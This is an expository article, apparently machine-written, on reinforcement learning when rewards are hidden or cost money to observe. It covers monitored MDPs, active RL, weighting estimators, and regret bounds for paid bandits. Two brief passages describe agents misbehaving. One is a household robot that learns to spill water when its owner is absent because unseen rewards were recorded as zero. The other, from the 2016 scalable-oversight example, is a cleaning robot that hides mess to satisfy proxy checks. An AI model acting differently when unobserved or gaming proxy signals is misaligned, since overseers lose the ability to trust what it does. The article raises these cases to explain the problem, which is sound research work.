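# Deep reinforcement learning when rewards are observed only intermittently or at a cost

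## What it means for a reward to go unseen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop in which, at every time step, the agent observes its state, performs an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward is a number, and the standard theory assumes that the agent sees it after every action. In many tasks it doesn't, because a sensor breaks, a supervisor goes home, or measuring the reward every time is too expensive.

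### The agent and its reward

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor in which an agent starts in the second cell from the left and can step left or right. A coin in the leftmost cell gives a small reward, a coin in the rightmost cell gives a large one, and every other cell gives zero. Suppose the corridor has six cells, the coins are worth 1 and 10, and an episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the agent reaches a coin.

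The state is the cell where the agent stands, and the action is a step left or right. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every earlier step. With γ = 0.9, stepping left earns a return of 1, and walking four steps right earns 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the optimal policy here is to walk right.

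Q-learning is a common way to find such a policy. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and all estimates at zero, the first step onto the large coin raises the estimate for that step to 5. On the next trip, the estimate for the preceding step rises to 2.25, and in this way the coin's value spreads back along the corridor.

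Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. For example, an episode that ends at the large coin makes a step to the right more likely in every cell along the way. Buffet and colleagues treat these as the two main families of methods, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives each a chapter. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values or computes the policy.

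Q-learning and policy gradient methods both need the reward r. If one reward is missing, Q-learning cannot compute the update for that step. A policy gradient method is affected more, because the missing reward is part of the return of every earlier action in the episode.

### Three ways to lose sight of a reward

In the literature, ⊥ denotes a reward that the agent earned but did not see. The simplest scheme makes each reward visible with some probability p, the observation rate, whatever the agent does. Visibility can be decided at random per episode or per step, and the choice affects which methods can learn. If a tenth of episodes are visible in full, an ordinary learner can train on those, but if a tenth of steps are visible, almost no episode is complete. Even at p = 0.9 per step, all the rewards in a 100-step episode are visible only about once in 38,000 episodes (0.9 to the power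 100). A policy-gradient method that needs whole returns therefore has almost no data to train on, whereas Q-learning can still use each visible step.

In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses at each step whether to see the reward at a fixed query cost c. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, define the return in this setting as the sum of all rewards, seen or not, minus c for every query.

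Whether the agent sees a reward can also depend on its situation. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a household robot that gets feedback from its owner, who is sometimes out, and from smart sensors, which do not cover every room. Their model, the monitored MDP, adds a separate process, with its own states and costs, that determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent may have some influence over that process, for instance by saving unfamiliar chores for when the owner is home, but seldom full control. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, give a similar example of a plant-watering robot in a house where a moisture sensor for every pot would cost too much.

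Under all these schemes, unseen rewards still count towards the score. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour et al., 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops observing rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling add a button to the corridor. Pushing it has a cost, but the agent can't see the coins' rewards otherwise. The optimal policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, so an agent that follows it collects the large reward every time and never sees it. The agent does need the button while it is learning, because otherwise it can't find out which coin is worth more.

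An unseen reward still counts and is not necessarily zero. If the household robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody scolds it, but the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner watching. If the designers record every unseen reward as zero, a spill in front of the owner scores, say, −1 and a spill in an empty house scores 0, so training favors spilling when nobody is watching.

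### Missing, sparse, late and noisy rewards

Unseen rewards are easy to confuse with several older reward problems in reinforcement learning. In the corridor, the four steps to the large coin earn 0, 0, 0 and 10. The table gives invented examples of what a learner might receive for those steps.

| Trouble | What the learner receives | Why learning is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0, 0, 0, 10 | Most steps give no hint of where the coin is |
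| Missing | 0, ⊥, 0, ⊥ | The 10 counts, but the learner never gets the number |
| Delayed | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | The number arrives late, and the learner must work out which step earned it |
| Noisy | 0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 8.9 | Every number arrives, and each is somewhat wrong |

Sparse rewards are always visible, so an agent that receives a zero knows the reward was zero, whereas an agent that receives ⊥ could have earned any reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling separate the two problems by making the corridor's rewards dense. Each empty cell now carries a penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin, so the agent gets an informative number at nearly every step. The coins' own rewards stay hidden until the agent pushes the button, which it must still do to learn the optimal policy. Researchers often address sparsity with bonuses for visiting new states. These can improve exploration,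 but as Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out, they cannot replace the reward that the agent is supposed to maximise.

Delayed rewards look closer to unseen ones, since one could say that the owner's scolding for the spilled water comes in the evening. But the same paper points out that the water may dry before the owner gets back, so an unseen reward, unlike a delayed one, may never arrive.

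Noise is a separate problem from missing rewards, but the two can occur together, as when a tired evaluator reviews only a few cases and makes mistakes on them. Much of the theory leaves noise out by assuming a truthful monitor, which shows either the exact reward or nothing. Hidden rewards also differ from hidden states, the subject of a large literature on partially observable problems. In those problems the agent sees its rewards but is unsure which state it is in, the reverse of the situation with hidden rewards.

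### Why a reward would have a price

Schulze and Evans motivate their work with a medical trial of two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate whether one worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, and £1 million of evaluations, the difference between the mean evaluations is tiny. Whether to continue the trial depends on whether another evaluation is worth £5,000, and at some point it no longer is. A standard bandit model (a decision problem with a single state and several actions, or "arms") leaves out this cost, so the decision to explore further depends only on the estimated differences between the arms.

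The omission is harmless when a programmer writes the reward function once, in advance, as with the score of a video game, because computing each reward then takes almost no work. In the trial, each reward takes new work to obtain, as it does when a company pays customers for their opinion of a new product. The trial also shows why unseen rewards have to count, since a patient recovers or fails to recover whether or not a doctor evaluates them.

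The effect of c depends on its size relative to the rewards. If c is tiny, the agent can always query and run an ordinary algorithm. If c is huge, it should never query and should act on what it already knows. In between, it has to choose which rewards are worth seeing, and ordinary algorithms aren't designed to make that choice.

Human judgement is the other expensive source of rewards. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of driving in a busy city and holding a conversation, whose goals people understand through concepts such as safety and enjoyment that are hard to write as a formula. A person can instead judge actions as they happen, but spending one second on each of ten million steps would take 116 days without sleep. Krueger and colleagues add that keeping a person on call is costly, and that an agent which acts much faster than a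 human cannot get instant rewards from one. A reward can also be hard to measure. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn and colleagues, 2016) notes that a robot's reward may depend on the unknown positions of objects or on its user's emotional state.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), agents learned Atari games and simulated robot locomotion without access to the reward function, while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. This is not quite the same as an observation rate of 0.01, because the people compared pairs of short clips instead of assigning numerical rewards.

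### The proposal of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gave an influential statement of this problem, which it called scalable oversight. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's owners care how happy a user would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training episode. The designers therefore rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can do well on these by hiding the mess.

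Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes but is evaluated on the reward from all episodes. They distinguished a random setting, where rewards are revealed at random, from an active setting, where the agent requests the rewards it would learn most from. They found the active setting more interesting. In the same year, Krueger and colleagues presented a workshop paper on the version with an explicit query cost.

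The baseline they suggested is to throw away the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. They expected it to learn very slowly. At an observation rate of 10%, it needs ten times as many episodes to see the same number of labelled ones. The challenge was to use the unlabelled episodes to learn almost as fast as if every episode were labelled.

They listed four ways to try:

- Train a model that predicts rewards from the labelled episodes, and let it estimate the payoff of the others, with less weight where it is unsure.
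- Choose which rewards to request so that this model improves faster, for instance by asking about salient events.
- Use the unlabelled transitions in the value updates. A walk down the corridor shows which cell leads to which, even if the coin at the end shows ⊥.
- Use the same transitions to improve a model of the environment, for methods that plan with one.

The experiments they proposed start with balancing a pole on a cart or swinging up a pendulum, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, to test whether an agent could still learn nearly as quickly as when it sees every reward. They thought success quite likely because the reward in such tasks is so simple. Atari games would come next, where the agent might learn to rely on the score displayed on the screen, and then robot locomotion with a human giving the rewards. They reported no results, but their proposals fairly accurately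 predicted what people went on to try.

### What to plot against the observation rate

Researchers who vary how many rewards an agent sees must choose how to measure its performance. Three measures are in use: the return after a given number of steps of experience, the return for a given number of labels, and the return net of query cost. The best method can be different under each one. Here are three imaginary learners that each take 10,000 steps, with a query cost of 0.5.

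| Learner | Labels seen | Total reward | Reward per step | Reward per label | Net of query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 4,000 |
| Asks one time in 10 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.80 | 8 | 7,500 |
| Asks one time in 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 50 | 4,950 |

The learner that always asks earns the most per step, the one that asks one time in 100 earns the most per label, and the one that asks one time in ten earns the most net of query cost. The net ranking changes with the query cost c. At c = 0.1 the learner that always asks comes out ahead, with 8,000 against 7,900 for the one that asks one time in ten, and at c = 5 the one that asks one time in 100 does best. A claim that one method beats another net of cost therefore means little unless the cost is given.

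Comparing the policies that learners produce with the same number of labels is more sensible than comparing their ratios of reward to labels. The ratio is infinite for a learner that collects any positive reward without requesting a label. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari et al., 2025) uses a fixed label budget in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction. It studies which states to label so that the learned policy performs best. Such comparisons still depend on what counts as a label. The budget in this paper counts states, and one label on a state that appears in the data hundreds of times covers all those appearances. The share of the data with a known reward can therefore be far higher than the share of states labeled.

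Methods also differ in how they use each label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) adopts the same budget but, unlike the earlier set-up, keeps the labelled examples to train a reward model. Two curves may therefore reflect rather different amounts of information at the same label count.

The measured effect of lowering p also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. When p falls from 1 to 0.1, fixing the amount of experience cuts the number of labels tenfold, while fixing the number of labels requires ten times as much experience. The performance of a baseline that discards unlabelled episodes drops steeply as p falls if experience is fixed, but stays flat if labels are fixed, because the baseline trains on the same number of labelled episodes whatever p is. With labels fixed, a method that learns something from unlabelled steps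 may even improve as p falls, since each label comes with more unlabelled experience.

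## Theory of rewards hidden at random

When each reward is visible with probability p, regardless of what the agent does, a learner can handle missing rewards (⊥) in four ways. It can skip those steps. It can record zeros for them. It can record zeros and multiply every visible reward by 1/p to compensate. Or it can use a prediction b of the reward, recording b when the reward is hidden and b + (r − b)/p when the real reward r is visible.

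An estimate is unbiased if its average equals the true average. Weighting by 1/p is unbiased because a reward r that is observed a share p of the time, and multiplied by 1/p when it is, contributes r on average. The corrected prediction is also unbiased, however bad the prediction b is, because its average is b + p × (r − b)/p = r. Weighting is the same formula with b = 0. It stays unbiased only if no later step rescales the weighted rewards. GRPO, a training method for language models, does rescale them.

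Skipping a hidden reward leaves no value for that step, but if p is constant, the observed rewards are a random sample of all the rewards, so their average is unbiased. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, give the example of a power outage that erases some records, and prove that an ordinary bandit algorithm can ignore the missing rewards. With n arms and T pulls, its regret grows at most as √(nT log T / p), and no algorithm can do better than √(nT/p) on every problem. At p = 0.01, the regret is about ten times what it would be if every reward were visible. The regret per pull depends on n/(pT), where pT is the expected number of labels, so unlabelled pulls don't reduce it in this setting.

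Zero-filling is biased, since its average is pr. At a constant p this does little damage to a learner that gathers its own data, though fixed datasets raise other issues. Every expected reward and return shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. In a plain policy-gradient method, zero-filling is the same as weighting by 1/p with a smaller learning rate. But zero-filling can change the best policy when the learner adds in a term that does not shrink. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per task but sees it only a tenth of the time, and uses 0.2 worth of electricity per task, which is always metered. It gains 0.8 per task, but after zero-filling it appears to lose 0.1, so it learns to stay in its dock.

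*Online Semi-Supervised Learning in Contextual Bandits with Episodic Reward* (Lin, 2020) tested zero-filling on a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a description of the situation before it picks an arm. The situations were 5,000 images of handwritten digits, the arms were the ten digits, and a correct answer earned a reward of 1. The zero-filling learner got 10.8% right at p = 0.5, about the same as blind guessing, and 2.5% at p = 0.01. When a reward is hidden, Lin's alternative updates only the statistics on the images, and it got 11.0% and 7.9%. But recording a zero also leaves this algorithm's reward statistics unchanged, so the two updates should be identical and the gap is hard to interpret. Guessing the hidden reward from clusters of similar images did better, with 26.7% at p = 0.5 and 31.3% at p = 0.1. The higher score with fewer visible rewards suggests that the experiment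 was noisy, and all the scores are low.

### When some rewards are easier to see than others

Zero-filling can make the learner prefer the wrong action when the chance of seeing a reward depends on the state or the action, as with the household robot's spills in an empty house. Suppose action A always earns 1 and shows its reward 20% of the time, while action B always earns 0.5 and shows its reward 80% of the time. The zero-filled averages are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the learner settles on B and earns 0.5 less per step than it would with A. More data doesn't correct the error. Weighting does, if it divides each visible reward by the p of the action taken. A's visible rewards then count as 5 and average out to 1, while B's count as 0.625 and average out to 0.5.

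Skipping also gets this example right, because within each action the visible rewards are still a random sample. Skipping fails when something else affects both the reward and its visibility. Mahrooghi and colleagues describe a clinical trial in which patients with severe side effects tend to drop out. As an invented example, suppose half the patients on treatment X suffer side effects and do not recover, and only 10% of them report back. The other half recover, and 90% of them report. The recovery rate for X is then 90% among patients who report, but 50% overall. If 70% of patients on treatment Y recover, and patients on Y report at the same rate whether or not they recover, a learner that skips patients who don't report prefers X.

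Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that in such problems, any method that ignores the side effects can have regret proportional to the number of patients. Avoiding this requires recording side effects for every patient, including those who never report an outcome. The learner can then average the outcomes within each group and weight the averages by group size, which gives X its true 50%, or it can weight each report by one over its group's reporting rate. Either way, the regret again grows only with the square root of the number of patients. The increase in regret from missing reports depends on the average of 1/p across patients, where p is the reporting rate of a patient's group. For X this average is (10 + 1.11)/2, or about 5.6. Half of X's patients report, so the average would be 2 if reporting did not depend on side effects.

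Whether a reward is observed can also depend on its value, as when people decline to state their income because it is unusually high. Weighting then requires estimating how the probability of observing a reward depends on its value, even though the missing values are unknown. Mahrooghi and colleagues handle this case only when they have another variable that is informative about the reward and, given the action and the reward, is independent of whether the reward is missing.

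If p is zero for some action, there are no observed rewards to reweight. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* handles this case pessimistically. Its algorithm tries to see each reward at least once, then treats any reward it has never seen as the worst possible. In the paper's illustration, one door leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to a snake or a treasure chest that the agent can never see. The agent takes the gold. It may be passing up the treasure, but it could not learn this from any amount of experience.

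Weighting also requires the right p. If the learner believes the probability is q when it is really p, the corrected estimate averages b + (p/q)(r − b), which differs from r by (p/q − 1)(r − b). This bias is the relative error in the probability times the error in the prediction b, so it is zero if either the probability or the prediction is right. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust. For example, if the average reward is 0.8 and the learner believes p is 0.2 when it is 0.1, plain weighting is 0.4 too low on average, while a prediction of 0.7 reduces the shortfall to 0.05.

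### The variance of a corrected estimate

Being right on average is not enough if each estimate is wildly off. The corrected estimate varies for two reasons. The reward itself varies, which contributes Var(r). In addition, for any given r, the correction equals (r − b)/p with probability p and zero otherwise. A quantity that equals x/p with probability p and zero otherwise has mean x and mean square x²/p, so its variance is x²/p − x², or x²(1 − p)/p. Putting x = r − b and averaging over rewards gives

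Var = Var(r) + ((1 − p)/p) · E[(r − b)²]

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) states the formula in a more general form, in which p may differ from case to case. The estimator is older than that paper. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), survey statisticians, missing-data researchers and, recently, machine-learning researchers each arrived at it independently.

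For example, if a reward is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, then Var(r) = 0.16. With p = 0.1, the factor (1 − p)/p is 9. The table shows what the learner records in each case. The predictor in the last row is wrong on 5% of steps.

| Method | Sees a 1 | Sees a 0 | Sees ⊥ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward visible (p = 1) | 1 | 0 | – | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Weight by 1/p (b = 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.36 |
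| Correct a constant (b = 0.8) | 2.8 | −7.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Correct a good predictor | 1, or 10 if it predicted 0 | 0, or −9 if it predicted 1 | the prediction | 0.8 | 0.61 |

Plain weighting is 46 times as noisy as observing every reward, because it counts unseen rewards as zero when most rewards are 1. Using a constant guess at the average reward removes most of that noise. Using the predictor reduces the noise further, although the resulting estimate can still be −9 for a reward that is never below zero.

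These variances are per step, which favors the learner that sees every reward, because it uses ten times as many labels as a learner at p = 0.1. With N labels, the learner at p = 0.1 takes 10N steps, so the variance of its average is the table's figure divided by 10N. For general p, the variance of the average after N labels is [p·Var(r) + (1 − p)·E[(r − b)²]]/N.

| Variance per label | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
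|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.736 | 0.794 |
| b = 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Good predictor | 0.16 | 0.105 | 0.061 | 0.051 |

With the constant baseline, the variance per label is 0.16 at every p, the same as for a learner that skips the unlabelled steps. The good predictor lowers the variance by using what it learned from labelled steps to estimate rewards on unlabelled ones. As p falls, its variance per label approaches its mean squared error of 0.05, so unlimited unlabelled experience is worth at most 3.2 times as many labels unless the predictor improves.

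When p can vary, a designer does best to reveal rewards more often where the predictor is likely to be wrong. On survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. But misjudging where the predictor errs can greatly increase the variance. Suppose the predictor is off by 1 on 1% of the steps, and the designer, trusting it there, reveals those rewards with probability 0.001. Those steps add 0.01 × 999, or about 10, to a variance that would otherwise be below 1. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes this problem and proposes adjusted probabilities whose variance is never higher than that of revealing labels uniformly at random.

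Another mistake is to correct a prediction with a label that was used to train the predictor. If the predictor has memorised the label, its error is zero, so the prediction goes uncorrected. *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues, 2020) avoids this in work on medical records. The outcome of a treatment is often recorded in a doctor's notes, and someone must read the chart to extract it. Few patients therefore have a labelled outcome, but all have rough proxies such as diagnostic codes. The method predicts each labelled patient's outcome with a model fitted to other patients. It then adjusts the predictions until the remaining errors are, on average, unrelated to the variables in the Q-function, and finally runs Q-learning on all patients. The paper proves that the result is at least as precise as Q-learning on the labelled patients alone, even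 if the prediction model has the wrong form.

### Whole episodes

Long episodes with every reward visible are too rare to train a policy-gradient method on. When episodes differ in length, the fully visible ones are also unrepresentative, because they tend to be short. If each reward is visible with probability p = 0.9, a 10-step episode is fully visible 35% of the time and a 100-step one almost never. If a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, nearly all the fully visible episodes are short ones that ended in a fall.

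Correcting the reward at each step lets the learner use every episode. If the 100 rewards are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.8, the return averages 80 with a standard deviation of 4. At p = 0.9, weighting by 1/p raises the standard deviation to 5. After 100,000 episodes, the learner estimates the average return with an error of about 0.016, while a learner that uses only complete episodes has about three of them and an error of about 2.5. At p = 0.1, complete episodes effectively never occur. Weighted returns still have the right average, with a standard deviation of 27, which the good predictor reduces to 8.

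Q-learning can update on every step by using the corrected reward in place of r. But it takes a maximum over estimated values, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. If two actions are both worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger estimate averages 0.56. Unbiased rewards therefore don't guarantee unbiased values, which is another reason to want a corrected reward with low variance.

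### What unlabelled steps teach

Even on unlabelled steps, a learner observes which cell of the corridor leads to which, so seeing the reward at the coin once is enough to work out the value of every cell along the way. A learner that skips these steps discards this information.

At p = 0.1, a thousand tries of an action in a given state yield a thousand observed transitions and about a hundred rewards. Whether the shortage of rewards matters depends on whether the rewards or the transitions are harder to learn. The average reward is a single number, whereas the transitions are a probability for every state the action might lead to. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*'s analysis, the number of tries required for the transitions grows with the number of states, and the number required for the rewards grows with 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability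 of seeing a reward. In a problem with thousands of possible next states and rewards visible a tenth of the time, the transitions could well take more tries to learn than the rewards.

The final theorem doesn't establish a saving of that kind, because its whole bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ. The bound is on the number of steps on which the agent acts more than a margin ε worse than the target policy. The paper also shows that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence, but only for a bandit, which has no dynamics to learn. The theory leaves open how much unlabelled steps help in a large problem.

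### Losing the state as well

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) study systems in which a faulty channel can drop the state along with the reward. At each step, the pair arrives with a probability that may change over the episode but never falls below p₀. The agent knows when a pair is missing, but it still has to act and never receives the pair later. Chen and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that faces the same missing observations.

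Their algorithm keeps every transition model that is consistent with the data so far, and in each episode it follows the best policy under the most favourable of them. It learns about a transition only when it sees the states at both ends, which happens with probability p₀² if both are visible at the floor rate. For S states, A actions, K episodes of H steps each, and leaving out logarithms and a term that does not involve p₀, the regret is at most about

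⌈1/(−log(1 − p₀²))⌉ · √(H³S²AK)

The brackets mean rounding up. The factor in front is 1 at p₀ = 0.9, 4 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.1, and for small p₀ it is close to 1/p₀². Because the regret per episode falls only as 1/√K, making up for a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many episodes. In a bandit where only rewards are missing, ten times as many pulls are enough at p = 0.1.

The difference is probably smaller than this comparison implies, because 1/p₀² comes from an upper bound. At p₀ = 0.1 the agent can use about one transition in a hundred, and estimation errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so by a simple count it would need about a hundred times as many episodes. That is still ten times as many as when only the rewards are hidden.

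Chen and colleagues also prove a sharper bound, which grows as √(SAK) like the best bounds for when every state is observed, but it holds only for observation rates above 1 − 1/A. With four actions, that means observing the state in more than three-quarters of steps. An agent needs about A tries to test every action after a missing state, so states must go missing less than once every A steps. The sharper bound also applies only after many episodes. With a minimum observation rate of 1 − 1/A², for example, it takes roughly S⁶ episodes, or 64 million for a problem with 20 states. Chen and colleagues conjecture that 1 − 1/A is a true threshold, below which different strategies are necessary.

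Hidden states cause problems beyond missing data. An agent that misses only rewards always knows where it is, and its best policy doesn't change. When states are hidden, the agent must work out its position from the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. It then has to plan over sequences of actions, and four actions over ten steps give more than a million sequences for each starting state. The best achievable return can also fall. It doesn't fall in the corridor, because every step succeeds and the agent can track its position by counting steps, but on a slippery floor the count would soon be wrong.

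Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, get a bound without the 1/p₀² factor. In their model, each action has its own probability of revealing the next state. When a state is revealed, the agent also sees the sum of the rewards since the last revealed state, and it commits to a sequence of actions to follow until the next one. Under the common assumption that transitions and rewards are linear in d features, the value of a whole sequence is linear in 2d features. Regret then grows at the same rate as when every state is observed, whatever the probabilities.

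Part of the explanation is that the benchmark is again the best policy under the same limits, so if the agent rarely sees the state, the policy it has to match rarely sees it either. The other part is that the algorithm starts with an accurate estimate of how each action changes the features. Ryabchenko and Mou get this estimate from separate exploratory data in which the next state is always visible. The amount of data required grows with the square of the number of episodes, so a thousand episodes require at least millions of samples. The algorithm also relies on an idealised routine that finds the best sequence among infinitely many. Some of the difficulty of rarely seeing the state is therefore in the preparation rather than the regret.

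Ryabchenko and Mou ran the algorithm on two simulated rivers of six states each. In the first, the best policy is always to swim upstream. The learner found this policy faster when it saw the state 5% of the time than when it saw it 50% of the time, because long periods without seeing the state made it keep swimming upstream. In the second, the reward is in the middle and the current pulls the agent away from it. The agent earned more the more often it saw the state, because it has to know its position to correct its course.

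## Theory of rewards the agent must pay to see

In active reinforcement learning (ARL), each query costs c and the agent's policy determines how often it queries. A fixed query rate is a poor choice over a long run because the agent keeps paying for queries after it has learned which action is best. For example, an agent that queries on a tenth of its steps pays an average of 0.1c per step.

### The formal problem

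Schulze and Evans define an ARL problem as an ordinary decision problem, with states, actions, transitions, rewards and a time horizon, plus the cost c. The agent knows all of these except the transitions and the rewards. At each step it picks a pair (i, a), where a is an ordinary action and i is 1 if it queries and 0 if it does not. The environment produces the reward r and the next state in the same way for either value of i. The agent sees r and pays c only if i = 1, so its return is

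Return = Σ (rₜ − c·iₜ)

The agent sees the next state whether or not it queries the reward, so it can learn the transitions without querying. It can query only the current step's reward, which Krueger and colleagues assume arrives immediately.

Most of the theory is about bandits, here with K arms and n steps. The regret is the expected value of Σ (μ* − rₜ + c·iₜ), where μ* is the average reward of the best arm. It compares the agent with one that already knows the best arm and never queries. For example, an agent that queries 100 times at c = 1, and on 200 steps pulls an arm whose average reward is 0.1 below the best arm's, has a regret of 100 + 20 = 120.

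### Why regret grows as n^(2/3)

Krueger and colleagues treat the paid bandit as a case of partial monitoring, the study of repeated decisions whose feedback may not include the reward. In this framework, a paid bandit has 2K actions, half of which hide the reward. Partial monitoring problems fall into four classes according to how fast the worst-case regret must grow with the number of rounds n: not at all (trivial), as n^(1/2) (easy), as n^(2/3) (hard) or as n (hopeless). Ordinary bandits are easy and paid bandits are hard, so if n grows 100-fold, this regret grows about 10-fold for an ordinary bandit and 22-fold for a paid one.

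The difference comes from nearly equal arms. It takes about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit, pulling the worse arm loses only Δ in average reward, so each observation loses little when the arms are close. In a paid bandit, every observation costs c, however close the arms are. The table shows the costs for n = 10,000 and c = 1, leaving out constants.

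| Gap Δ | Observations needed | Their cost in an ordinary bandit | Their cost in a paid bandit | Loss from always pulling the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

At a gap of 0.2 between the arms, the agent should pay to find the better one, and at 0.01 it should guess. The worst gap is near 0.05, where paying and guessing each cost several hundred. In general, if each query costs c and the agent plays n rounds, the worst gap Δ is (c/n)^(1/3). At that gap, the total query cost c/Δ² equals the loss from guessing, nΔ, and both equal c^(1/3)·n^(2/3).

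The same trade-off gives the number of queries to make. Suppose the agent queries each arm m times, at a total cost of Kmc, and then commits to the arm with the best average. Each average is off by roughly 1/√m, so the chosen arm may be worse than the best by about that much, which costs n/√m over the whole run. The total is

Kmc + n/√m

This is smallest when one more query on every arm costs as much as it saves, that is, when Kc = n/(2m^(3/2)). Solving for m gives m = (n/2Kc)^(2/3), and the total is then about 1.9·(Kc)^(1/3)·n^(2/3). For two arms and c = 1:

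| Steps n | Queries per arm | Share of steps queried | Total regret | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 184 | 3.7% | 1,105 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 855 | 1.7% | 5,130 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,970 | 0.8% | 23,800 | 0.02 |

The number of queries rises with the horizon n, but their share of all steps falls as n^(−1/3), because the agent can use what it learned for longer. Multiplying c by eight cuts the number of queries to a quarter and doubles the regret.

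These numbers ignore constants, which can be large. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, use the calculation to build an algorithm called Fixed-N. It takes any bandit algorithm whose regret after m labelled steps is at most G√m, labels the first (nG/2c)^(2/3) steps, and then keeps playing without labels. Its regret grows as c^(1/3)·n^(2/3), provided that the average loss per step is no higher after the labels stop than before. For the standard algorithm UCB, which pulls the arm with the highest plausible average reward, they use G = 8√(K log(Kn/δ)), where δ is a small probability of failure. With two arms, 10,000 steps, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, this means labelling about 3,460 steps, or 35%, compared with 3.7% in the table. The theory is therefore a better guide to how the share of queries should change with n and c than to the share itself.

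No algorithm can improve on the growth rate of the regret. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, prove that with B queries in total, the regret on some bandit is at least (n/140)·√(K/B) if B is at least K. With B = Km, this matches the n/√m above up to a constant. Tucker and colleagues prove that when each query costs c, the regret is at least of order c^(1/3)·n^(2/3). In their proof, every arm is a fair coin except one, which has a bias of about (c/n)^(1/3), so finding that arm adds about as much regret as ignoring it. As written, the proof gives a positive bound only with more than six arms.

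*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues, 2014) studies a closely related problem, in which the agent can pay c to see the reward of any arm, including arms it did not pull, and rewards may change adversarially. The paper's upper and lower bounds match up to logarithms. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends the lower bound to d situations, with the best arm to be learned separately in each, and gets (cKd)^(1/3)·n^(2/3). With one situation, this is the same rate as in the calculation above. Since the agent here can inspect a bad arm without pulling it, the n^(2/3) comes from the payments alone. As c goes to zero, the agent can look at every arm on every step, and the regret bound falls to order √(n log K), according to *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online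 Learning* (2024).

### Why standard exploration never queries

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward for each action it takes. Standard exploration methods rely on this, and Schulze and Evans show that they fail when the agent can take an action without observing its reward.

An optimistic agent adds a bonus to uncertain rewards and acts as though the inflated rewards were the true ones. Suppose neither of two arms has been observed, the optimistic estimate for each is 1, and the query cost is c = 0.1. The agent values pulling arm A at 0.9 with a query and at 1 without one, so it does not query. It sees ⊥, so its estimates stay the same and it faces the same choice on the next step. The bonus makes the agent pull uncertain arms but never makes it query their rewards.

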